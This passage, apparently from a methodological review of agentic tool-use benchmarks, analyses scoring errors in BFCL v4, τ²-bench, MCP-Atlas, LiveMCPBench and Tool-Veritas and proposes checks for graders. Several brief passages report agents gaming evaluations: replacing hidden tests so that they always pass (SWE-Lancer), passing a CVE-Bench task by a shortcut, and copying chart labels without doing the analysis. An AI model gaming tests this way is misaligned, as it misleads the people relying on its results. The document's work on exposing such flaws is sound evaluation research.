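| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge reads the final answer | MiniMax-M2.7 | 89 | 12 | 13.5% | 8–22% |
| BFCL v4 | Calls or state, compared with a reference | MiniMax-M2.7 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% | 15–26% |
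| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge reads the whole run | MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 29 | 30.5% | 22–40% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts and reflect only the uncertainty from small samples. They don't show whether τ²-bench or MCP-Atlas did better, but LiveMCPBench clearly did worse than τ²-bench. Newer models have since replaced both agents' models.

The experts' verdicts may also contain errors. The review took 89 hours, an average of about 10.8 minutes per run. If all three experts read every run, each reading took less than four minutes on average, which isn't long for a run with dozens of steps.

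### BFCL v4: every field has to match

In BFCL v4, the fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard, web search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks 30%, according to EvalScope. The rest comes from shorter tests, including some where the agent should notice that none of the available functions fits.

The audited tasks use two scoring methods. In single-turn tasks, a program parses the agent's call and compares it with a reference call. In multi-turn tasks, the program runs the agent's calls and the reference calls on separate copies of a simulated service, such as a file system or a trading account. It compares the copies after each turn, and one failed turn fails the whole conversation.

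Kovalenko and Redchych describe some gaps in this comparison. The program skips private fields such as the file system's current directory, so it misses a move to the wrong folder unless a later call exposes it. The code also contains a check on the order of the calls, but the developers have disabled it.

For public fields, the comparison is strict. The program failed 25 of the 50 multi-turn conversations that the auditors examined closely, and in 20 of those the state didn't match the reference. Some of these agents had left out a required action. Others had done the work but differed from the reference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the task. *Asking Earns Nothing* reports that one agent failed for writing "32.0 PSI" where the reference had "32 PSI".

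Some references are wrong. *Asking Earns Nothing* lists 31 faulty items among the 800 in the multi-turn part, including two scenarios with a credit-card year off by one. A search of 151 items that all the strong models had failed found 27 of the 31, and a separate human review of 100 items found the other four. The true number is probably higher, because most items had no human review and the search couldn't find a wrong reference that one of the strong models happened to match.

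### When asking a question costs the agent a pass

The user's messages in BFCL's multi-turn tasks come from a fixed script, so the agent gets no answer if it asks a question. It fails if it asks instead of making a call in a turn where the reference has one. Kovalenko and Redchych found that the reference includes a destructive action, such as deleting a file or placing an order, in 322 of the 734 turns in the basic set, always without a request for confirmation first. An agent trained to confirm every payment would therefore lose points.

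Half of the 800 items include a turn where the agent lacks a function or detail it needs. The agent should ask for what is missing, but the program doesn't score that turn. In one item, the user asks to buy 100 shares at $150 but doesn't name the company, Apple, until the next message. With an added instruction not to ask questions, GPT-5.4 guessed the symbol "PROM". The simulated exchange rejected the order, and the agent later bought Apple and passed. Qwen3.6-27B guessed Apple and placed the order. When the user named the company, it had nothing left to buy, so it made no call in that turn and failed.

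The same instruction raised GPT-5.4's score on the items with a missing detail from 31.5% to 45.0%. It also doubled the share of unscored turns in which the agent tried to change something without that detail, from 11.4% to 22.8%. Part of the higher score reflects better work. Across all the item types tested, about 55% of the newly passed runs were ones where the agent had previously fallen silent on a later turn. But a developer who used this score to choose instructions would choose the one that makes the agent guess more often. (Newer models have replaced both of these.)

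*Asking Earns Nothing* points out that the July audit didn't cover the turns with missing information, so its 20% error rate may not include this problem.

### τ²-bench: a wrong total and a missing return

τ²-bench compares databases and looks for required text, much as the original τ-bench does. Of its 11 wrong verdicts, eight were false failures and three were false passes. These partly cancel out in the total. Correcting all 11 would raise the agent's score by five runs, or 4.5 percentage points.

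In one false failure, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. She has two reservations left:

$402 + $306 = $708

The agent gave this total. Its final database matched the expected one, and all five expected actions matched too. But the run failed because the program searched the reply for the string "1628" and didn't find it. According to the auditors, $1,628 includes the reservations that the customer was cancelling, which would account for the other $920.

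The auditors blame both the wrong total and the rigid text search, but only the wrong total matters here. An LLM judge that accepted any wording would still have rejected $708 if its answer key listed $1,628.

The audit labels this set of tasks "Retail", but its example involves flight reservations, which belong to the airline tasks. Either the sample included both retail and airline tasks or the example came from elsewhere, so the 9.8% may not describe the retail tasks alone.

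In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the expected database was also unchanged. The do-nothing agent passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks for the same reason.

The auditors rightly present this as a weakness of scoring the final state, but the reference may also be wrong. The expected database comes from the reference actions, so the task's author evidently didn't expect a return. If the shop's policy allowed one, the reference was missing two actions, and adding them would make the state check work. If the policy didn't allow one, the transfer may have been reasonable, and the experts' objection is weaker.

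### MCP-Atlas: checking the answer claim by claim

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) scores the factual claims in an agent's final answer, without requiring a fixed path or answer format. Its 1,000 tasks use 36 real servers, programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. Each task has a list of claims that a correct answer should contain, 4.7 on average. An LLM judge compares the final answer with one claim at a time, and gives 1 if the answer covers the claim, 0.5 if it covers part of it and 0 if it doesn't. The run passes if the average is at least 0.75. The benchmark also records a reference path for each task, which doesn't affect the verdict. Its designers use the path to check that the task can be solved and needs the tools, and to diagnose failures.

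One task is to find the abstract of a paper on advertising, and the start date and locality of the company's campaign with the highest engagement rate. Three campaigns are tied for the highest rate. The table shows how two invented answers score under the scoring rule. The first gets all the dates wrong. The second finds only one of the three campaigns but describes it correctly.

| Claim | Wrong dates | One campaign of three |
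| --- | --- | --- |
| Title of the paper | 1 | 1 |
| Abstract | 1 | 1 |
| Three campaigns tie at 15% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Their start dates | 0 | 0.5 |
| Their localities | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.8 (pass) | 0.7 (fail) |

The first answer passes even though the start date was one of the three things the user asked for. When there are four or more claims, an agent can always get one completely wrong and still pass. A task's author could prevent this by marking some claims as essential.

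The judge's instructions also generally let it accept a number within 5% of the right one, so an agent that reported a refund of 40 euros for the kettle instead of 38.50 might pass. The judge should be stricter when precision matters, but it has to decide when that is.

The judge isn't given the tool calls, so, like other tests of the final text, it can't detect when an agent reached the right answer without doing the work. The auditors list scoring only the answer among the faults of the two benchmarks with LLM judges, but this must refer only to MCP-Atlas, because LiveMCPBench gives its judge the whole run.

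Bandi and colleagues had three models judge the same runs by 20 agents. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. For any one agent, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth, depending on the judge. (Newer models have replaced all of these.)

This is much less than the 13.5% error rate in the audit, but a judge that wrongly passes ten runs and wrongly fails ten others still produces the correct pass rate. All three judges also used the same claims and saw only the final answers, so they would tend to miss the same problems.

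### LiveMCPBench: a judge that reads the whole run

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives agents 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools. Many tasks depend on current information such as news or share prices, so a fixed answer would soon be out of date. Instead, an LLM judge reads the request, the tool descriptions, the agent's run and a list of key points the agent had to achieve, then decides whether the run succeeded.

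Mo and colleagues compared several judge models' verdicts with people's verdicts on runs by Claude models. DeepSeek-V3, their default judge, agreed with people about 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini about 75%. By the benchmark's own figures, about a fifth to a quarter of these two judges' verdicts on those runs were questionable.

The audit ran the benchmark with OpenBench rather than the original set-up. By default, this software package uses GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. It also has a model write new key points for every evaluation and uses the human-written ones only as a backup. The error rate of 30.5% (interval 22% to 40%) is roughly what one would expect from Mo and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1 mini. It is therefore better evidence about this version of the scorer than about the original design with a stronger judge.

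The auditors attribute the errors to success verdicts that the run doesn't support and to criteria that change between evaluations. In the refund example, one list of key points might require an identity check and a refund, while the next might require a refund and a message stating the amount. Run B, which skipped the identity check, would fail the first list and pass the second.

Keeping the key points fixed would remove this source of variation, but it might not make the verdicts more accurate. In Mo and colleagues' tests, most judges agreed with people more often when a model had written the key points.

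### The same agent scored 57.9% and 76.8%

The auditors also ran all 95 LiveMCPBench tasks 23 times with the same set-up. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

Each repetition started from scratch, so the agent could take a different path, the model could write different key points, and the judge could reach a different verdict on the same evidence. The scores combine all three sources of variation, so they don't show how much came from the judge. To find out, somebody would have to save one set of runs and have the judge score it repeatedly, first with fixed key points and then with new ones each time.

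The pass rate had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the 23 repetitions, which suggests that something affected many tasks at once, such as an outage of a web service that several tools relied on. If the outcomes of the 95 tasks were independent and the pass rate averaged 69.4%, the expected standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points, and it would be that high only if every task had the same chance of passing. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and those that nearly always pass or nearly always fail add little variation, so the figure expected under independence is lower still. With only 23 repetitions, a shared cause is far from certain.

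A single run of this benchmark is a poor basis for comparing agents. The standard deviation between runs is 5.4 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time. In Mo and colleagues' original results, eight of the 12 models scored between 39% and 48%. If scores in their set-up varied as much as in the audited one, much of the ranking among those eight could be due to chance.

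MCP-Atlas has less of this problem because it has about ten times as many tasks, so random errors largely average out. More tasks wouldn't correct for a judge that consistently makes the same mistake.

### Tool-Veritas: required conditions before the judge

The auditors also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas. A program first checks gates, which are conditions that the state left by the agent must meet. An LLM judge may then assess qualities that a program can't easily check, but it can't pass a run that failed a gate. In the kettle example, the gates could require exactly one refund of 38.50 euros for order 4417, and the judge could assess whether the reply explained the refund clearly. Run C, which never issued the refund, would fail however convincing its reply was. Run B would still pass unless the shop recorded identity checks and a gate required one.

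The auditors tested six models on 70 tasks and compared the verdicts with those of human experts.

| Model | Passed the gates | Passed the benchmark | Passed by experts | False failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 63 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 61 | 64 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 58 | 64 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 37 | 41 | 4 |
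| Total | 348 | 346 | 365 | 19 |

The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%), with no false passes. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B are long obsolete.

The auditors compare this figure with the 69% to 90% agreement they found for the other four benchmarks, but acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. Tool-Veritas has different agents and different tasks, which its own makers designed. The tasks also seem fairly easy. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of the time, about the same as MCP-Atlas's agreement rate. To show that Tool-Veritas scores runs better, the auditors would need to apply its method to the other benchmarks' tasks and runs.

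The absence of false passes is still encouraging, especially for a company that mainly wants to avoid deploying an agent that doesn't do its job. However, Tool-Veritas failed 74 runs, and the experts considered 19 of them successful. At least 17 of those 19 had failed at a gate, so most of the errors came from conditions that were too strict or incomplete. We can learn little about the LLM judge from these results, because only two runs that passed the gates went on to fail.

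These false failures also distort the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-4o mini by eight tasks according to the benchmark, but by only two according to the experts.

They also show why it matters that the audit used one agent model per benchmark. With the same tasks and rules, Tool-Veritas was wrong about none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 8.6% of GPT-4o mini's. The error rates for the four audited benchmarks could shift by as much with another agent, for example one that phrases its answers differently or makes more harmless changes.

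## Checks that expose wrong verdicts under each rule

The July audit took 89 hours of expert reading. A benchmark's designers can find many of the same errors with less work by giving the scoring program runs and answers whose correct verdict they already know, and many of these tests don't need an agent. If the program fails a good run or answer, or passes a bad one, the program or its answer key has a fault.

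### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues, who found that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, also wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two ways a score can mislead. A benchmark has task validity if agents can complete its tasks when, and only when, they have the ability it is meant to measure. It has outcome validity if it passes every run that completed the task and no others. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, lacks task validity because an agent could replace the hidden tests with one that always succeeds and score 100%. GAIA's scorer falls short on outcome validity when it rejects "the Louvre" because the expected answer is "Louvre".

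The one-page form, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 10 questions on tasks, 20 on outcomes and 13 on how the designers report results. These outcome requirements bear on tool-using agents:

| Scoring method | What the checklist requires |
| --- | --- |
| Match with the whole answer or part of it | Accept equivalent expressions and extra words |
| Match with part of the answer | Handle negation, reject lists of every possible answer, and use answers that are hard to guess |
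| Value in a set form | State the required form in the task, and make guessing unlikely to succeed |
| State check | Accept every state that a successful run can produce, cover what should stay unchanged, and reject trivial changes |
| LLM judge | Show evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people, and resist manipulation |

None of the 20 outcome questions covers a rule that compares tool calls with a reference path, so designers of path-based benchmarks have to find their own tests.

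Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. Some points rest on claims in a benchmark's own paper. τ-bench got credit for verified reference solutions and for having a single correct final state, but later audits found exceptions to both. The checklist is a good guide to what needs testing, but reading a benchmark's documentation can't replace the tests.

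### Altering a reference path

A designer can test a path rule by changing a correct path in four ways:

1. Submit a valid alternative, which must pass. For the kettle refund, the agent could look up the order before checking the customer's identity, as in run D.
2. Remove or move a required step, which must make the run fail. Removing the identity check produces run B. Moving it after the refund is just as bad.
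3. Add a harmless lookup, which must not change the verdict unless the benchmark also measures efficiency.
4. Change an important argument, such as order 4417 to 4471, which must make the run fail. TRAJECT-Bench's exact match would miss this because it compares only tool names.

A program can produce most of these variants. A path of six calls gives six deletions and five swaps of neighbouring calls, and scoring them takes seconds. Deciding which variants are still correct is slower because it requires somebody who knows the policy. Valid paths that use different tools take even more work because a person has to think of them.

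If the rule gives partial credit, the designer also has to check that every bad variant scores below the pass mark. CORE gives 0.833 to the robotic-arm run that never opens the gripper, so that run would pass if the mark were 0.8.

The second test also helps with state checks. If a run passes without a required step, as run B does, that step needs a separate check.

The unaltered reference solution should pass too, and designers should rerun it periodically. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer software, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because live websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. But rerunning the reference solution does little to expose errors in τ-bench's references, because even a wrong reference matches the database it produces.

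### Rewording requests and adding similar tools

An agent should make an equivalent call when a request is reworded. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested this in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (2025), using 200 single-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL). A language model reworded each request without changing its meaning, and one of the researchers checked 50 of the rewordings and found no errors. In a separate test, they kept the original requests but added tools with related functions, which raised the average number of tools from 2.7 to 5.6.

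The table gives the percentage of calls that the leaderboard's program accepted. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

| Model | Original | Reworded request | Similar tools added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.5 | 85.0 | 96.5 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 96.5 | 83.5 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 94.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
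| GPT-4o mini | 92.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| o1-mini | 90.5 | 77.0 | 88.5 |

(The paper also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, but its three scores are identical to GPT-4o mini's and don't match the percentage drops printed beside them, so they are probably a copying error.)

Rewording the requests lowered scores by 7 to 17.5 points, and much of this drop seems to come from grading errors. One request asks about the humidity in "Miami,Florida", and the grader accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location. When the reworded request said "Miami,FL", agents entered "Miami, FL" and failed. The grader would also pass a call that gave only "FL", which names the state but not the city.

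Between 70% and 90% of the errors after rewording were mismatched argument values like this one. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor plausibly attribute most of the failures to the grader, but they don't report how many of the mismatched values were equivalent, so some may be mistakes by the agent. A designer who runs this test should read the calls that fail only after rewording before adding their values to the accepted list.

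Adding tools lowered scores by only 1 to 7.5 points. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor treat these errors as real, but at least one is debatable. Asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, an agent used an added tool that returns the whole league table instead of the tool that returns one team's rank. The table contains the answer, so the added tool may have created a second valid path that the reference doesn't include. Designers who add tools therefore have to check whether any of them can also complete the task.

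Changing the meaning of a user's message or corrupting the information an agent receives tests the agent more than the grader. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added ambiguous or contradictory remarks to users' messages, and errors or missing data to tool results, while trying to keep every task solvable. On τ²-bench, the success rate of GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, fell from 81% to 72% with the altered messages and to 61% with the altered results. A shop would want to know this about an agent, but the drops aren't evidence that the scoring rule is wrong.

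### Prepared answers for an output rule

Output rules are easier to test because the designer only has to write some answers. For the refund, where the task asks for JSON with the amount 38.50, they might include these:

| Prepared answer | Correct verdict | Fault if the verdict is different |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `{"refund_amount": 38.5}` | pass | The program compares numbers as text |
| The same JSON with an extra line break | pass | The program compares layout |
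| `{"refund_amount": 83.50}` | fail | The program checks only the form |
| "The refund was not 38.50" | fail | The program ignores negation |
| "38.50, 45.00 or 83.50" | fail | The program accepts a list of candidates |

Zhu and colleagues count a wrongly formatted answer as a real failure if the task specified the format, so an answer that gives the correct amount in an ordinary sentence should fail here too.

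Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested a grader for agents that analysed anonymised biological data from BioMysteryBench and ended with a line beginning "Answer:". The grader used several kinds of rule, such as lists of accepted names and ranges for numbers. To test it, Kassis wrote 17 correct answers and 32 deceptive ones that it should reject, including negated answers, hedged guesses, extra items and numbers outside the allowed range.

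The standard rules rejected only 16 of the 32 deceptive answers. Kassis tried three stricter rules, which rejected answers with negation words, answers with alternatives or slashes, and answers of more than 15 words. Together they rejected 31 of the deceptive answers and accepted 16 of the 17 correct ones. The standard rules had also rejected the remaining correct answer, because the program reads only the first number in an answer.

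When Kassis applied the stricter rules to the real answers, no score changed. The grader had loopholes, but the agent, which ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, hadn't benefited from them. A model that hedges more might benefit, so the comparison is worth repeating whenever the model changes. Strict rules can also fail correct answers on other tasks. For example, a ban on negation words would reject "no mutation" where that is the right answer.

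A second set of 313 prepared answers covered all 60 problems and exposed two bugs. In one problem, the program rewrote sample names with an underscore, but the key's pattern had no underscore, so correct answers failed. In another, the pattern for "LINE" also accepted "LINE-2". Fixing the bugs gave credit to four runs that had wrongly failed.

Kassis also found that some keys in a set of climate questions ended in a stray comma. The program rejected "evaporation" because the key was "evaporation,". Correcting this changed 32 verdicts on seven questions. Submitting each key unchanged would not have revealed the error, because the commas would have matched. The prepared answers should therefore include the plain term as a person would write it.

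### Agents that do nothing

A do-nothing agent takes very little effort to run and shows how many of a benchmark's tasks can be passed without doing any work. The checklist covers whether designers report such results, but the designers of at least seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had not. In WebArena, a do-nothing agent passed 4.4% of tasks. The right answer to some of those tasks is "N/A", and the LLM judge accepted an empty reply as correct.

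A low score for an agent that returns empty replies doesn't rule out other ways to pass without doing any work. If a benchmark accepts any refusal, an agent that always answers "I'm sorry, our policy doesn't allow that" will pass every task where refusing is correct. Designers can also test this agent and one that makes a single lookup and stops.

Tasks that agents pass surprisingly often are also worth checking. In CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents consistently passed one type of task. The agent was supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but it could also pass by contacting the server itself. Fixing this flaw lowered success rates by 10%.

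### Repeated runs

A single run can give a misleading picture of an agent even if the verdict is correct. Most measurements of how much results vary between runs come from programming tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix. The score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The variation remained at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random.

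*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of the same benchmark in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per task and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Larger differences need far fewer runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Hy4-Preview ranked first and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash second among eight agents in all three rounds, although some agents' scores varied by several points.

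An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same across runs even when its verdicts on individual scenarios change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same GLM-5.1 coding agent five times. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

Scoring one set of saved runs several times tests the grader instead of the agent, and would help explain LiveMCPBench's wide spread of scores. A program that compares text or databases will normally give the same verdicts each time, but an LLM judge may not. Repetition does not expose a consistent mistake, such as a wrong total in the answer key.

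### Reading passes as well as failures

Developers have an obvious reason to read failed runs, since each false failure they find raises their agent's score. Reading only those runs can make the score less accurate. As an illustration, suppose a grader passes 90% of good runs and fails 80% of bad ones. An agent does the task properly in 60 of 100 runs:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
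| Good runs | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Bad runs | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The score of 62% is close to the true 60%, although 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. If staff read only the 38 failed runs and correct the six false failures, the score rises to 68%, which is further from the true score. They also have to read the 62 passed runs to find the other eight errors.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, estimate how many runs a reviewer needs to read. If a flaw affects a given share of runs and the reviewer notices it with a certain probability, the chance of finding no examples in n runs is:

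(1 − share affected × probability of noticing)^n

If a flaw affects 5% of runs and a reviewer notices 80% of cases, reading 75 runs brings the chance of missing the flaw entirely to just below 5%. At the July audit's average of 10.8 minutes per run, that would take about 13.5 hours.

Language models can narrow down which runs people read. Mohl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instructions for finding four kinds of flaw in agents' runs: unclear answer formats, tasks that agents could pass by guessing, access to the answers, and broken tools. They compared the results with human judgments of 742 cases. Newer models have since replaced both. In the table, "found" is the percentage of flawed runs that the model flagged, and "cleared" is the percentage of sound runs that it did not flag.

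| Flaw | GPT-5.4: found | GPT-5.4: cleared | Sonnet 4.6: found | Sonnet 4.6: cleared | Flagged by either: found | Flagged by either: cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear answer format | 25 | 97 | 45 | 89 | 61 | 87 |
| Open to guessing | 93 | 86 | 44 | 94 | 93 | 83 |
| Access to answers | 70 | 84 | 42 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
| Broken tools | 74 | 89 | 17 | 92 | 78 | 83 |

GPT-5.4 alone detected only 25% of unclear formats, though the 95% interval is wide (13% to 51%). At that rate, ruling out a flaw in 5% of runs would take about 240 runs instead of 75. Combining the two models raised detection to 61%, but the published figures imply that only about 30% of their flags for unclear formats were correct, and about 15% of those for broken tools. People therefore have to check the flags. The human reviewers could also see the models' output, which may have made them agree with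 the models more often.

The models did find real faults in CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research. In one task, the agent had to name the colour of a line in a chart. The answer key was "blue", and the scorer rejected "light blue" and the code for a matching colour. In another, the agent had to give the labels of two lines, and it copied them from the plotting code without running the analysis. A reviewer who reads only failures could find the first fault but would miss the second, because the copied labels passed.

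### Correcting a score for known errors

Once people have labelled enough runs, they can estimate the grader's error rates and correct the total. Let t be the true success rate, a the share of good runs that pass, and b the share of bad runs that fail. The expected score s is:

s = ta + (1 − t)(1 − b)

Solving for t gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

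t = (s + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

In the illustration, a is 0.9, b is 0.8 and s is 0.62, so t is 0.42/0.7, or 0.6. A second agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 55%, so the true 10-point gap between the two agents appears as 7 points. The grader overrates agents with a true success rate below two thirds and underrates those above it. An agent that never succeeds scores 20%, and a perfect one scores 90%.

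The correction adds uncertainty because a and b are estimates. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad runs, and the grader scores an unlimited number of others. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of about 6.7 points either way around the corrected 60%. If people instead labelled 200 random runs by the agent and ignored the grader, the interval would be about 6.8 points either way. The correction therefore gains almost nothing for a single agent in this example. It saves work mainly when designers reuse the same labels for many agents, which is safe only if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them.

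A grader's error rates often differ between agents, as Tool-Veritas's uneven false failures showed. Suppose two agents both have a true success rate of 60%. The grader passes 20% of each agent's bad runs, but it passes 90% of the first agent's good runs and only 80% of the second's, perhaps because the second phrases its answers differently. Their scores are 62% and 56%. Correcting both with the first agent's error rates gives 60% and 51.4%, so the correction widens a false gap from 6 points to 8.6.

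Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case with multiple-choice questions, where the correct answers were known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B (both are old models). The uncorrected verdicts of an LLM judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval excluded zero.

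The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For that model, a + b − 1 was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler got steadier results with PPI++, which starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's other verdicts only to adjust it. With PPI++, Gemma came out ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

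Too few labels can also make the result meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that missed most faults and flagged none in one batch of conversations, which left nothing to correct. Even an accurate correction changes only the overall rate. In the illustration, it recovers the true 60%, but the same 14 runs still have the wrong verdict.

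### Matching checks to scoring rules

| Check | Path-based scoring | Output-format scoring | State check | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid alternative path | Finds a reference that is too narrow | No use | Finds an expected state that is too narrow | Someone who knows the tools and the policy |
| Required step removed or moved | Finds missing requirements | No use | Shows which steps leave no trace | Seconds of computing, plus marking the required steps |
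| Harmless lookup added | Finds penalties for extra calls | No use | Finds checks that include irrelevant records | Seconds of computing |
| Request reworded | Finds accepted arguments that are too narrow | Finds keys that depend on the wording | Finds strict matching of stored text | New runs, and a check that the meaning is unchanged |
| Similar tools added | Finds missing alternatives and confused agents | Finds confused agents | Finds confused agents | New tools and new runs |
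| Correct answer in another reasonable form | No use | Finds false failures | Useful for text stored in the database | A few answers for each rule |
| Wrong, negated or hedged answer | No use | Finds false passes | Useful for text stored in the database | A few answers for each rule |
| Do-nothing agent | Finds credit for avoiding mistakes | Finds empty replies that pass | Finds tasks that require no change | Almost nothing |
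| Repeated runs | Show how much the agent varies | Show how much the agent varies | Show how much the agent varies | A full set of runs each time |
| Saved runs scored again | Useful with an LLM judge | Useful with an LLM judge | Rarely useful | One more scoring pass |
| People reading passes and failures | Finds both kinds of error | Finds both kinds, if they read the whole run | Finds both kinds, if they read the whole run | About 11 minutes per run in the July audit |
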